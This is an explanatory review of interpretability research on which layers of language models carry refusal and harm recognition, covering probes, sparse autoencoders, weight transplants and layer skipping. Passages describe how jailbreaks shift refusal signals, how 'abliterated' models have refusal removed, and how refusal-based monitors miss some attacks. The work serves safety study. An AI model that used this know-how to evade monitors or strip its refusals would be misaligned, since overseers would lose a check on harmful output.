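# Where safety-relevant computation sits in a language model's layers, and how well interpretability tools capture it

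## Layers, the tools that read them, and three meanings of "where"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token.

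Some of the computation in a model's layers matters for safety. A chat model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb must somewhere distinguish that request from a harmless one, and must somewhere turn the distinction into a refusal. Researchers have looked for the layers that do this, and for the layers involved in lying and planning ahead. Others have measured how well interpretability tools, the methods for reading a model's internal vectors, work at each layer. Together, the two lines of work raise the question of whether the tools fail most at the layers where safety depends on them. The answer depends partly on what it means for a computation to be "at" a layer.

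### The residual stream

Researchers call each token's running vector the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the rule for layer ℓ in two steps:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) applied to h(ℓ−1)

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ) applied to h′(ℓ)

Here h(0) holds the starting vectors of all the tokens. The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that h(ℓ) equals h(0) plus everything that the attention parts and MLPs of layers 1 to ℓ add.

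Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer deletes it, which a layer can do by adding the same vector with its sign reversed. So if layer 10 of a 40-layer model adds a vector that marks a request as dangerous, the mark may still be visible at every layer up to layer 40, even though only layer 10 produced it and even if no layer in between used it.

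How long information lasts in practice varies. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that the stream's vectors at neighbouring layers point in similar directions, especially in larger models, but much can change over longer distances. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small design and followed written vectors to the output. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths.

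Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers compare them by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 20 is at 77% in a 26-layer model and at 25% in an 80-layer one. Some researchers number layers from 0 and others from 1, which shifts these figures slightly. Relative depth is only a rough measure, because the halfway points of two models need not be the same stage of processing. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimated how many statistically distinguishable states the residual stream passes through and found fewer than one per twenty layers in models with 7 billion parameters or more. The paper attributes this to strong correlation between successive updates and warns against concluding that most layers are idle.

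### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, the vectors the model produces while it runs. The researcher collects activations from one layer, labels each with the property of interest (harmful or harmless, true or false), and fits weights that predict the label. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe has the form

ŷ = logistic(w · h(ℓ) + b)

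where w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and the logistic function squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in activation space. A cheaper way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other.

Accuracy depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off between yes and no, so many studies instead report AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If a lie detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones.

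High probe accuracy is evidence only that information about the property is present, and even then it can mislead, because a flexible probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the label or fit noise in a small dataset. One safeguard that Barez and colleagues recommend is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the property is absent, because it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe. The choice of layers also matters, because researchers can see how accuracy changes across the model's full depth only if they probe every layer. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), they usually either do this or go straight to the middle layers, on the view that these are richest in information.

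A probe finds what its maker already has labels for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and tries to break an activation into parts that may each mean something. There are good reasons to expect many parts in few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the model probably packs many signals into overlapping directions. An SAE therefore uses a dictionary much larger than the activation itself. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million entries on Google's Gemma 2 models, including every layer of the 26-layer and 42-layer versions. Their SAEs have two halves. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths f, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from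 that list:

f = threshold(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constants. The threshold step sets every entry of f below a learned cut-off to zero. Each column of D is a direction that one entry of f switches on; the usual name for such a dictionary entry is a latent. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

so the SAE has to rebuild the activation well while using few latents. A larger λ gives a sparser description and usually a worse copy.

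What the SAE fails to rebuild is its reconstruction error, usually given as ‖x − x̂‖² divided by ‖x‖². If the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE returns (3, 3), the error is 1/25, or 4%. Definitions vary. Lieberum and colleagues divide instead by the error of always guessing the average activation, and the two percentages are not interchangeable. Either way a small error can hide a serious omission. If an activation has a squared length of 100, and a separate component marking the request as harmful accounts for 1 of that, an SAE that misses this component entirely and rebuilds the rest perfectly has an error of just 1%. Lieberum and colleagues' main measure was accordingly the loss increase, which is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces the real activation. That catches omissions the model needs for ordinary text, though not necessarily omissions that matter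 only for rare, dangerous requests. (A related tool, the transcoder, imitates what an MLP does to its input instead of copying a single activation.)

SAE results also complicate the idea that information persists across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) matched latents between neighbouring layers and found that more than half appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later ones. A match required a correlation of at least 0.95, so a signal that changed only slightly would count as gone.

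### Readable, causal and stored

To learn whether a model uses information, a researcher has to change something and watch the behaviour. Most causal tests on activations use removal, patching or steering. Removal subtracts the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction w, leaving h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w. Patching copies all or part of an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to an activation. Researchers can also intervene on weights, the fixed numbers learned in training, by editing them or copying them from one model into another.

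"Where is harmfulness in this model?" can thus mean at which layers a probe can read it, at which layers changing it changes behaviour, or in which layers' weights training stored the relevant ability. An invented four-layer model shows how much the answers can differ. Only two numbers in the final token's residual stream matter, a and r, and both start at 0. Layer 1 gathers evidence from the earlier tokens and adds 1 to a if the request is harmful. Layer 2 processes grammar and changes neither number. Layer 3 adds a to r. Layer 4 changes neither number, and the model refuses if r is above one half. Before safety training, the model was the same except that layer 3 ignored a, so r stayed at 0 and the model complied with every request.

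| Layer (relative depth) | (a, r) after the layer, harmful request | AUROC of a probe for harmfulness | Safety-trained model, after setting a to 0 at this point | Untrained model, after copying in this layer's trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (25%) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | complies | complies |
| 2 (50%) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | complies | complies |
| 3 (75%) | (1, 1) | 1.0 | refuses | refuses |
| 4 (100%) | (1, 1) | 1.0 | refuses | complies |

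A probe can read harmfulness at all four layers, but harmfulness causally affects refusal only at layers 1 and 2, and the weights that make the model act on it are in layer 3. The same probe would score 1.0 at every layer of the untrained model, which never refuses anything. The causal layers also depend on the property being tested. Setting r instead of a to 0 stops the refusal after layers 3 and 4 but has no effect after layers 1 and 2.

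Real models show similar gaps. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, represents the expertise of a conversation partner who never states any credentials. They used 28 synthetic dialogues with four levels of expertise. A probe was most accurate at layer 8 (10% depth), scoring 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40 (50%). They then patched in the activation difference between matched dialogues and measured how much of it reached a readout at the last layer (1 means all of it). The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36 (45%). Part of this rise is expected because a change made close to the readout has fewer layers in which to fade, and a change made at the readout itself scores about 1 by construction. But late patches also altered about one in three of the model's five most likely next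 tokens, while patches at layer 8 altered almost none. Although the study covers only one model and a small corpus, it shows that the layer where a probe works best can be a poor place to intervene.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, a task for which they knew the right algorithm. Nesting depth could be read from the stream, yet removing its direction did not reduce accuracy on their harder tasks. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points. But follow-up interventions inside the attention computation suggested that depth does help to direct attention. So removing a direction without effect does not prove that the model ignores the information, because the model may have another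 copy. The difference between what can be decoded and what the model uses also affects how to interpret a probe's weights. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the latents closest to a truth probe's direction need not be the ones that drive behaviour.

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the effect of steering at a single layer faded within a few layers, whereas the effect of steering across a range of layers reached the output. A weak result from steering one layer may therefore mean that the model corrected the change in later layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering shows that a direction can be used to change behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it for that purpose.

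The best-known evidence that causal and stored locations differ comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. For each fact, the researchers scrambled the subject's name, restored the clean activations a few layers at a time, and noted where this brought back the right answer. They then overwrote the fact by editing one layer's MLP weights. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8%. Knowing where the activations carried a fact was therefore almost no help in choosing which weights to edit. The experiment measures storage only indirectly, since a layer that accepts a new fact need not be the one that held the old one. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) comes closer by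 copying weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training, though this shows which weights can transfer refusal, not how the model computes it.

### The question in testable form

The worry about the tools is a claim about two curves over depth. The first is how much safety-relevant computation sits at each layer, measured for instance by how far the refusal rate falls when a researcher removes a direction there. The second is a tool's coverage, or how much of the relevant information or computation it recovers at each layer. For an SAE, this might be one minus the reconstruction error. For a given model, behaviour and tool, the worry is correct if the safety curve peaks where the coverage curve dips, and wrong if it peaks where coverage is average or good.

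A tool can work poorly in some layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it switches to the predicted next token. This would be a serious gap for a behaviour that the model settles in its early layers, but a minor one if the model settles it in the middle.

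Three problems can make the comparison misleading. The readable, causal and stored versions of the safety curve may peak at different depths, so a match with one is little evidence about the others. Using the same probe for both curves would be circular, because a probe failure would make the property look absent and the tool look weak at the same layer. Neighbouring layers also resemble one another, so 26 layers give far fewer than 26 independent observations, and two smooth curves can line up by chance.

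Above all, a fair test needs both curves from the same model. A refusal peak at 35% depth in a Llama model and an SAE error peak at 35% in a Gemma model may be unrelated, because relative depth only loosely matches stages of processing. Most studies include only one of the curves.

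## Refusal: moving weights from a safety-trained model into an untrained one

Refusal suits a search by layer because researchers can count how often a model declines a request instead of answering it. The search began with two papers from 2024. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that in each chat model it examined, one direction in the residual stream largely determines whether the model refuses. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* found that a few consecutive layers near the middle of a model matter most for telling malicious questions from ordinary ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, these are layers 6–12, or 19–38% depth, according to Baek's slides on the paper. Pretrained versions of the models, which had no safety training, did not show the same gap between the two kinds of question, so safety training probably created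 it.

Later results qualify both accounts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have their own directions, which share a common core. A July 2026 experiment on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that many layers carry refusal redundantly and that no single layer is indispensable.

Zong and colleagues used weight transplants to test directly which weights are enough to make a model refuse when it did not refuse before, which the evidence above does not show.

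### The transplants

The experiments used two pairs of models. The safety-trained donor and the recipient in each pair share an architecture, so any weight matrix from one fits into the other. The first pair has 28 layers and uses the Qwen2 architecture. Its recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and its donor is RealSafe-R1-7B, a version trained further on about 10,000 openly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusal. The second pair has 32 layers. Its recipient is Llama-3.1-8B, and its donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a model fine-tuned on a public safety dataset.

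The experiment on the Llama pair may not isolate the effect of safety training. The donor is derived from the "instruct" version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. If the recipient is the plain pretrained model, as its name suggests, the transplanted weights reflect ordinary instruction training as well as safety training.

Zong and colleagues took harmful prompts from three benchmarks, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. From each, they kept up to 30 prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered, and they read all the hybrids' answers by hand. The recipient therefore starts near 0 refusals and the donor near 30. A score of 15 means that a transplant carried over about half of the difference between the two models on those prompts, not that the hybrid would refuse half of all harmful requests.

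The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 for the coarser transplants. Transplants that cover a range of layers include both attention and MLP weights.

| Transplanted weights | 28-layer Qwen pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench | 32-layer Llama pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| MLP, all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
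| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every column. Zong and colleagues repeated the test in the Qwen pair with 100 prompts, filtered in the same way, and got 61 refusals from the MLP transplant and 8 from the attention transplant. Some of the gap may reflect size, since the MLPs in both architectures have several times as many weights as the attention parts. The donor's attention and MLP weights also adapted to each other during training, so a transplant of either set may fail because it doesn't fit the recipient's other weights, even if it matters in the donor.

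Transplanting the MLP weights also transferred refusals of harmless prompts. Zong and colleagues again kept only the prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. In the Qwen pair, the full MLP transplant refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts from TwinPrompt, and the attention transplant refused none. With 100 harmless prompts, the figures were 33 and 2. The Llama hybrid refused none of its 5 harmless TwinPrompt prompts and 3 of 18 from SGXSTest, so it looks more selective, although there is very little data.

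### Layers 8–11

Zong and colleagues found that MLP weights matter more, so they divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers, seven blocks in the Qwen pair and eight in the Llama pair, and ran a greedy search over them. Starting from the unmodified recipient, they tried each block on its own and kept the one that yielded the most refusals. They then added the remaining blocks one at a time in the same way until all were in place. They broke ties in favor of the block that produced more answers that were safe but not explicit refusals.

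All six searches, one for each combination of model pair and prompt set, picked layers 8–11 first. Zong and colleagues count layers from 0, so this is 29–39% depth in the Qwen pair and 25–34% in the Llama pair. These layers also fall within the range that the 2024 work on safety layers gave for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two pairs are too close in size to show whether they share an absolute layer number or a relative depth.

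The six-out-of-six result rests on narrow margins and ties. In the Qwen pair, layers 8–11 beat the next-best block by 7 refusals to 6 on TwinPrompt and by 10 to 9 on AdvBench, while five of the seven blocks tied at 3 on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, the corresponding counts were 2 to 1 and 1 to 0, and no block produced any refusals on SGXSTest, so the block was chosen by tie-break.

Margins this small are within the noise, because the models generated their answers with some randomness. Zong and colleagues also scored the hybrids on 30 harmless prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, adding blocks in the order that each of the three Qwen searches had found. Once all seven blocks are in place, the three hybrids are the same model regardless of order, yet they refused 3, 3 and 6 of the prompts.

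The result is still some evidence, because searches that picked blocks at random would almost never agree six times, though three searches on one pair of models are not independent trials. On the 100-prompt set, layers 8–11 again came first among single blocks in the Qwen pair, with 13 refusals against 11 for layers 20–23 and 8 for layers 4–7. Across the three smaller sets combined, the seven Qwen blocks, from first to last, produced 9, 13, 20, 13, 15, 10 and 9 refusals out of 90, with a broad peak about a third of the way up the model. Within layers 8–11, layer 8 (29% depth) did best on its own, with 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three sets.

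In the Llama pair, refusal appeared only when many blocks were transplanted together, and no block did much by itself. Transplanting layers 8–11 alone produced 3 refusals in 90 prompts, whereas transplanting all the MLPs produced 42, so refusal can't be located in layers 8–11 alone.

The effects of the blocks also don't simply add up. In the Qwen pair's TwinPrompt search, refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with the seventh. Five of the six searches contain a drop of this kind. On the 100-prompt set, the sequence was 13, 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and 61. The search method accounts for part of the final drop. At each step it keeps the highest of several noisy scores, which slightly inflates the running total, but at the last step only one block is left, so it has no scores to choose between. The larger swings are harder to explain this way. In the Llama pair, adding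 layers 20–23 (63–72% depth) as the last block on TwinPrompt raised refusals from 12 to 21, while adding the same layers as the seventh block on SGXSTest cut them from 8 to 4.

No single curve can show how much each layer contributes to refusal, because a block's contribution depends on which other blocks have already been moved and which prompts the researcher uses.

### Where the two families disagree

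Transplanting half the layers at a time gave different results in the two pairs, although the searches had given similar ones. In the Llama pair, the first half of the layers produced 30 refusals out of 90 and the second half produced 2. In the Qwen pair, the first half produced 29 and the second 38, and on the 100-prompt set the first half produced 24 and the second 44. The best single block in the Qwen pair is in the first half, but the second half as a whole produced more refusals. Someone who studied only the Llama pair would have concluded that the second half stores almost nothing about refusal.

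The training method may be one reason for the split. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) to refuse, starting from the base models and using three methods on each. In plain fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers. In reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, the sample answers begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe. In ORPO, the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers then measured the distance at each layer between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the typical length of an activation there.

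After plain fine-tuning and ORPO, this difference peaked at layers 22–27 in Llama (69–84% depth) and at layers 22–30 in Qwen3 (61–83%). After reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, it rose gradually through both networks without a sharp peak. The same base model can therefore end up with refusal concentrated or spread out, depending on its training. This would fit the transplant results, because the Qwen pair consists of reasoning models and the Llama donor had ordinary fine-tuning. But that is only a guess, since the two pairs also differ in architecture and safety data, and Zong and colleagues did not vary the training method. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison was not fully controlled either, since ORPO used 11,179 training prompts and the other methods used 20,000.

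### Restoring skipped layers

Transplants don't show which layers a finished model needs while it runs, but research on saving computation provides some evidence. FlexiDepth is a modified Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which a small added network chooses, for each token, which of layers 17–32 to skip. Layers 1–16 always run. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that this skipping weakens refusal. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the ordinary model gave harmful responses to 8.33% of prompts and FlexiDepth to 41.67%.

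Li and Harris then switched the skipped layers back on. The harmful-response rate fell to 9.6% when the layers were restored only while the model processed the prompt, compared with 36.4% when they were restored only while it generated the answer. Most of the computation that protects against these requests therefore takes place during prompt processing. Restoring the layers at that stage alone also raised refusals of harmless prompts on the XSTest benchmark from 12.0% to 27.6%. Restoring them at both stages brought harmful responses down to 7.6% and refusals of harmless prompts to 7.2%.

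To see which layers were responsible, they restored one at a time. The harmful-response rate before any restoration was 50.0%. These are the results they give for restoring a single layer while the model reads the prompt:

| Restored layer | Relative depth | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 56% | 21.9% |
| 20 | 63% | 21.9% |
| 23 | 72% | 46.9% |
| 32 | 100% | 50.0% |

Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its answer left the rate at 50.0%.

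Li and Harris do not state how many prompts they used for this test. The percentages match 7, 15 and 16 out of 32, so there may have been 32 prompts or a multiple of 32. The starting rate also differs from the 41.67% in their main comparison, which suggests that this test used a subset of those prompts. If there were 32 prompts, the large effect at layers 18 and 20 would be nine responses changing from harmful to safe. That is a sizeable change for one layer, but the sweep covered 16 layers and three ways of restoring each, so some large values will occur by chance.

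The zero at layer 32 is weak evidence that the layer is unimportant. Later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention, but no layer follows the last one to use its output for a prompt token. Restoring it during the prompt stage can therefore do little beyond changing the first token of the answer. The amount of restored computation also varies between layers. FlexiDepth skips layers token by token, so switching a layer back on affects only the tokens that would have skipped it, and a layer that few tokens skip will look unimportant even if it matters.

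The experiment does not test layers 1–16, because FlexiDepth never skips them. Layers 8–11, the block that came first in every transplant search, are all in this half.

Li and Harris also trained their own system, SafeDepth, to account for safety when choosing which layers to run. It can skip any of the 32 layers. On WildJailbreak, it reduced harmful responses from FlexiDepth's 41.67% to 30.21% while using 24.5% less computation, so running too few layers does not fully explain FlexiDepth's failures. A single later layer seldom determined whether the model refused. In a paired check, changing whether the model ran one later layer left 170 refusals unchanged and altered six, which is consistent with the evidence for redundancy.

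### Storage and run time

The transplant searches point to about 25–40% depth and the restoration experiment to about 56–63%, mainly because they measure different things. When donor weights at layers 8–11 make a recipient refuse, they write something new into the residual stream. All the later layers are still the recipient's own, so in the hybrids that do refuse, those layers must already have been able to turn the new signal into a refusal without any safety training. A model can therefore depend on layer 18 at run time even if safety training hardly changed that layer, because skipping it disrupts processing that began in earlier layers.

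The two results could not have contradicted each other. Zong and colleagues tested which weights are enough to bring refusal into a model, not which ones the donor needs, and Li and Harris did not test the lower half. The two studies also used different models and prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison with the transplants, because one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, has the same architecture as the second transplant pair. At every layer, they patched the residual stream between 256 matched harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, and after every training method, the effect on refusal was largest in late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) similarly found that the change accompanying refusal grows towards the output of a multilingual model. In Llama-3.1-8B, after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, the patching effect was smallest at layer 12 (38% depth),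 next to the block that transplanted best. The patching method itself produces part of the rise after that layer, as in Okamoto and Sarti's experiment.

Steering towards refusal also reduced successful attacks more at the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most than at the layers with the largest patching effects. In the reasoning-trained Gemma-2-9B, Nguyen and colleagues found that steering at the layers with the greatest difference (22–26, or 52–62% depth) lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points, while steering at the five layers with the largest patching effects (64–95% depth) lowered it by 5.8 points. In the plainly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. But steering Qwen3-8B at the layers with the greatest difference also ruined its scores on a test of general knowledge, so some of the apparent safety gain may have come from the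 model no longer being able to answer anything well.

The distinction between storage and run time also applies to attention, which can contribute to refusal at run time even though moving its weights, unlike moving MLP weights, mostly does not transfer refusal. Attention consists of parallel units called heads. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) traced a route from heads that detect harm to heads that push the model towards refusing, two steps that the next section distinguishes. Swapping only the detecting heads' output between a harmful and a neutral prompt shifted the refusing heads' contribution in five of six models. The shift covered 19.5–34.6% of the gap between the two prompts in one direction and 39.4–70.6% in the other.

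Attention can thus carry refusal at run time even where moving its weights into an untrained model transfers little refusal. The heads may move information between tokens as they learned to in pretraining, while safety training mainly changes what the MLPs do with that information. How much the heads matter also varies with training. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found that a single attention head had the dominant effect after plain fine-tuning, but MLPs dominated after the other two methods. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated after all three. A transcoder imitates only the MLP, so it would miss more of the run-time computation behind refusal in some of these models than in others.

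## Harmfulness: recognising harm as distinct from refusing

Chat models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Researchers can use these mistakes to check whether a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for chat versions of Qwen2 (28 layers), Llama 2 (32 layers) and Llama 3 (32 layers), all with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

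### Two token positions

In a chat prompt, a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word to close the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often when these closing tokens are missing. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At both positions, the model can attend to the entire instruction.

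At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for instructions the model had wrongly accepted or refused. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model had accepted were closer to the harmful average, and harmless instructions that it had refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last token of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and instructions grouped by whether the model had accepted or refused them.

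They repeated the comparison at neighbouring tokens, averaging over the middle layers. Both kinds of mistake were grouped by harm in all three models only at the last instruction token. Harm and refusal therefore differ here mainly in token position rather than depth. A researcher may read harm from one token and refusal from another a few places later at the same middle layer, so a curve over layers also depends on which token is probed.

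Subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, at the last instruction token, gives a harmfulness direction. A similar subtraction at the last prompt token gives a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of around 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction to the activations of harmless instructions makes all three models refuse them.

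### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the grouping. Activations at the last prompt token might also represent harm, but incorrectly, so that the model accepts a harmful instruction because they represent it as harmless. Ordinary steering cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since both directions produce refusals.

They therefore devised a task in which recognising harm and producing refusal words lead to opposite replies. After the user's request, they ask the model whether the request could cause harm. They tell it to answer "Certainly" (a word of agreement) if it could and "No" (a word that usually goes with refusing) otherwise. Their two worked examples follow.

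| Request | Reply without steering | Steering | Reply with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

Adding the refusal direction didn't change the reply to the cake request, but this is weak evidence because the reply was already "No". The bomb request is more informative. If the refusal direction marked a request as harmful, adding it should have kept the reply at "Certainly" or made that reply more likely. Instead the reply changed to "No", as expected if the direction promotes refusal-like words whatever the question.

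The test separates a judgement of harm from a tendency to produce negative words. However, answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it, so the test does not show whether the model also represents a decision to decline, separately from the words it uses to decline.

### What a refusal detector misses

Refusal is a good stand-in for harm on ordinary test prompts, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) built refusal directions for four small chat models from the average difference at the last prompt token. These directions detected harmful prompts with AUROCs between 0.986 and 0.998.

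A model can recognise a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it, and this is when a monitor is most useful. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts move the activations at the last prompt token towards acceptance, but some of these prompts still group strongly with harmful instructions at the last instruction token. A monitor that reads only the refusal direction would give those prompts a low score even though the model's activations mark them as harmful.

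Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, classifies prompts by the harm grouping instead. They report that it was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text. The harm signal also stayed largely unchanged after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. Latent Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 on Llorente-Saguer's test set of plainly worded prompts, catching 57.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%.

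Detecting harm directly can also fail. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions can vary between categories of risk, whereas refusal directions are more consistent, so a harm detector fitted to one category may work poorly on another. *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks as suppressing both directions before the model starts its answer, which suggests that some attacks weaken the harm signal too. As a remedy, it fine-tunes models to couple the two directions.

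Llorente-Saguer's experiments support the separation in more models. They cover Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3.5-0.8B (24 layers each), Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) and Gemma-3-1B (26 layers). Each model comes in a pretrained version, a chat version and an "abliterated" version, which is a chat model with the refusal direction removed from its weights. Harm detection in the abliterated versions stayed within 0.003 AUROC of the chat versions. So a model can lose much of its ability to refuse and still keep nearly all the information that a harm probe uses.

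The pretrained versions did about as well. With Llorente-Saguer's strongest type of probe, their AUROCs were within 0.013 of the best version in the same family. Recognition of harm therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, unlike the refusals that Zong and colleagues transferred with safety-trained weights. This seems to conflict with *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which did not find the same gap between malicious and ordinary questions in pretrained models. Both results could hold if the distinction starts as a small part of the activation, which a trained probe can isolate, and safety training then enlarges it.

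The cosine of 0.1 between the two directions doesn't by itself show that they represent separate concepts. Llorente-Saguer trained two probes on the same chat prompts, at the same layer and with the same harmful and harmless labels, changing only how the probes combined tokens. One used the last token, and the other took the largest value across the prompt's tokens in each dimension of the residual stream (max-pooling). Their directions were on average 73° apart. The choice of tokens alone can therefore produce a large angle, so the case for separating harm from refusal rests mostly on the model's mistakes and the reply-inversion test.

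### How detection changes with depth

Llorente-Saguer also fitted probes at every layer of the 12 models, each on max-pooled activations from 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Two of the probing methods score a prompt by projecting its activation onto a direction, so a longer activation vector can get a higher score. A third uses the angle between the activation and a direction, so the vector's length doesn't affect the score.

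In Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, the projection scores had an AUROC above 0.92 from the early layers onward. In all three versions of Qwen2.5, it fell below 0.80 across layers 2–20 (8–83% depth). The angular method's AUROC stayed above 0.95 throughout.

This valley covers the depths at which the transplant and layer-restoration experiments located refusal in other models. Someone who had used only the projection method might conclude that Qwen2.5 lacks information about harm in its middle layers, or that probes fail just where safety depends on them. Other readings from the chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B rule out both conclusions:

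| What the probe reads | Scoring method | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooled tokens, plain prompt | Projection | 2–20 | below 0.80 |
| Max-pooled tokens, plain prompt | Angle | 2–20 | above 0.95 |
| Max-pooled tokens, chat format | Projection | 12 | 0.929 |
| Last token, plain prompt | Projection | 14 | 0.977 |
| Last token, chat format | Projection | 12 | 0.991 |

The information is clearly present at half depth, but one combination of pooling, prompt format and scoring fails to detect it. The angular method recovers it from the same activations, so the failure may occur because activation vectors vary so much in length between prompts that the variation hides the effect of harm. Llorente-Saguer does not test this explanation.

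The best layer also depends on the method. On a small validation set, max-pooling did best at layer 22 (92% depth) in the Qwen2.5 chat model and at layer 5 (31%) in the Llama-3.2 one. With the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, the best layers were 12 (50%) and 11 (69%), respectively. Where the curves are flat, many layers are nearly tied, so which one came out best matters little.

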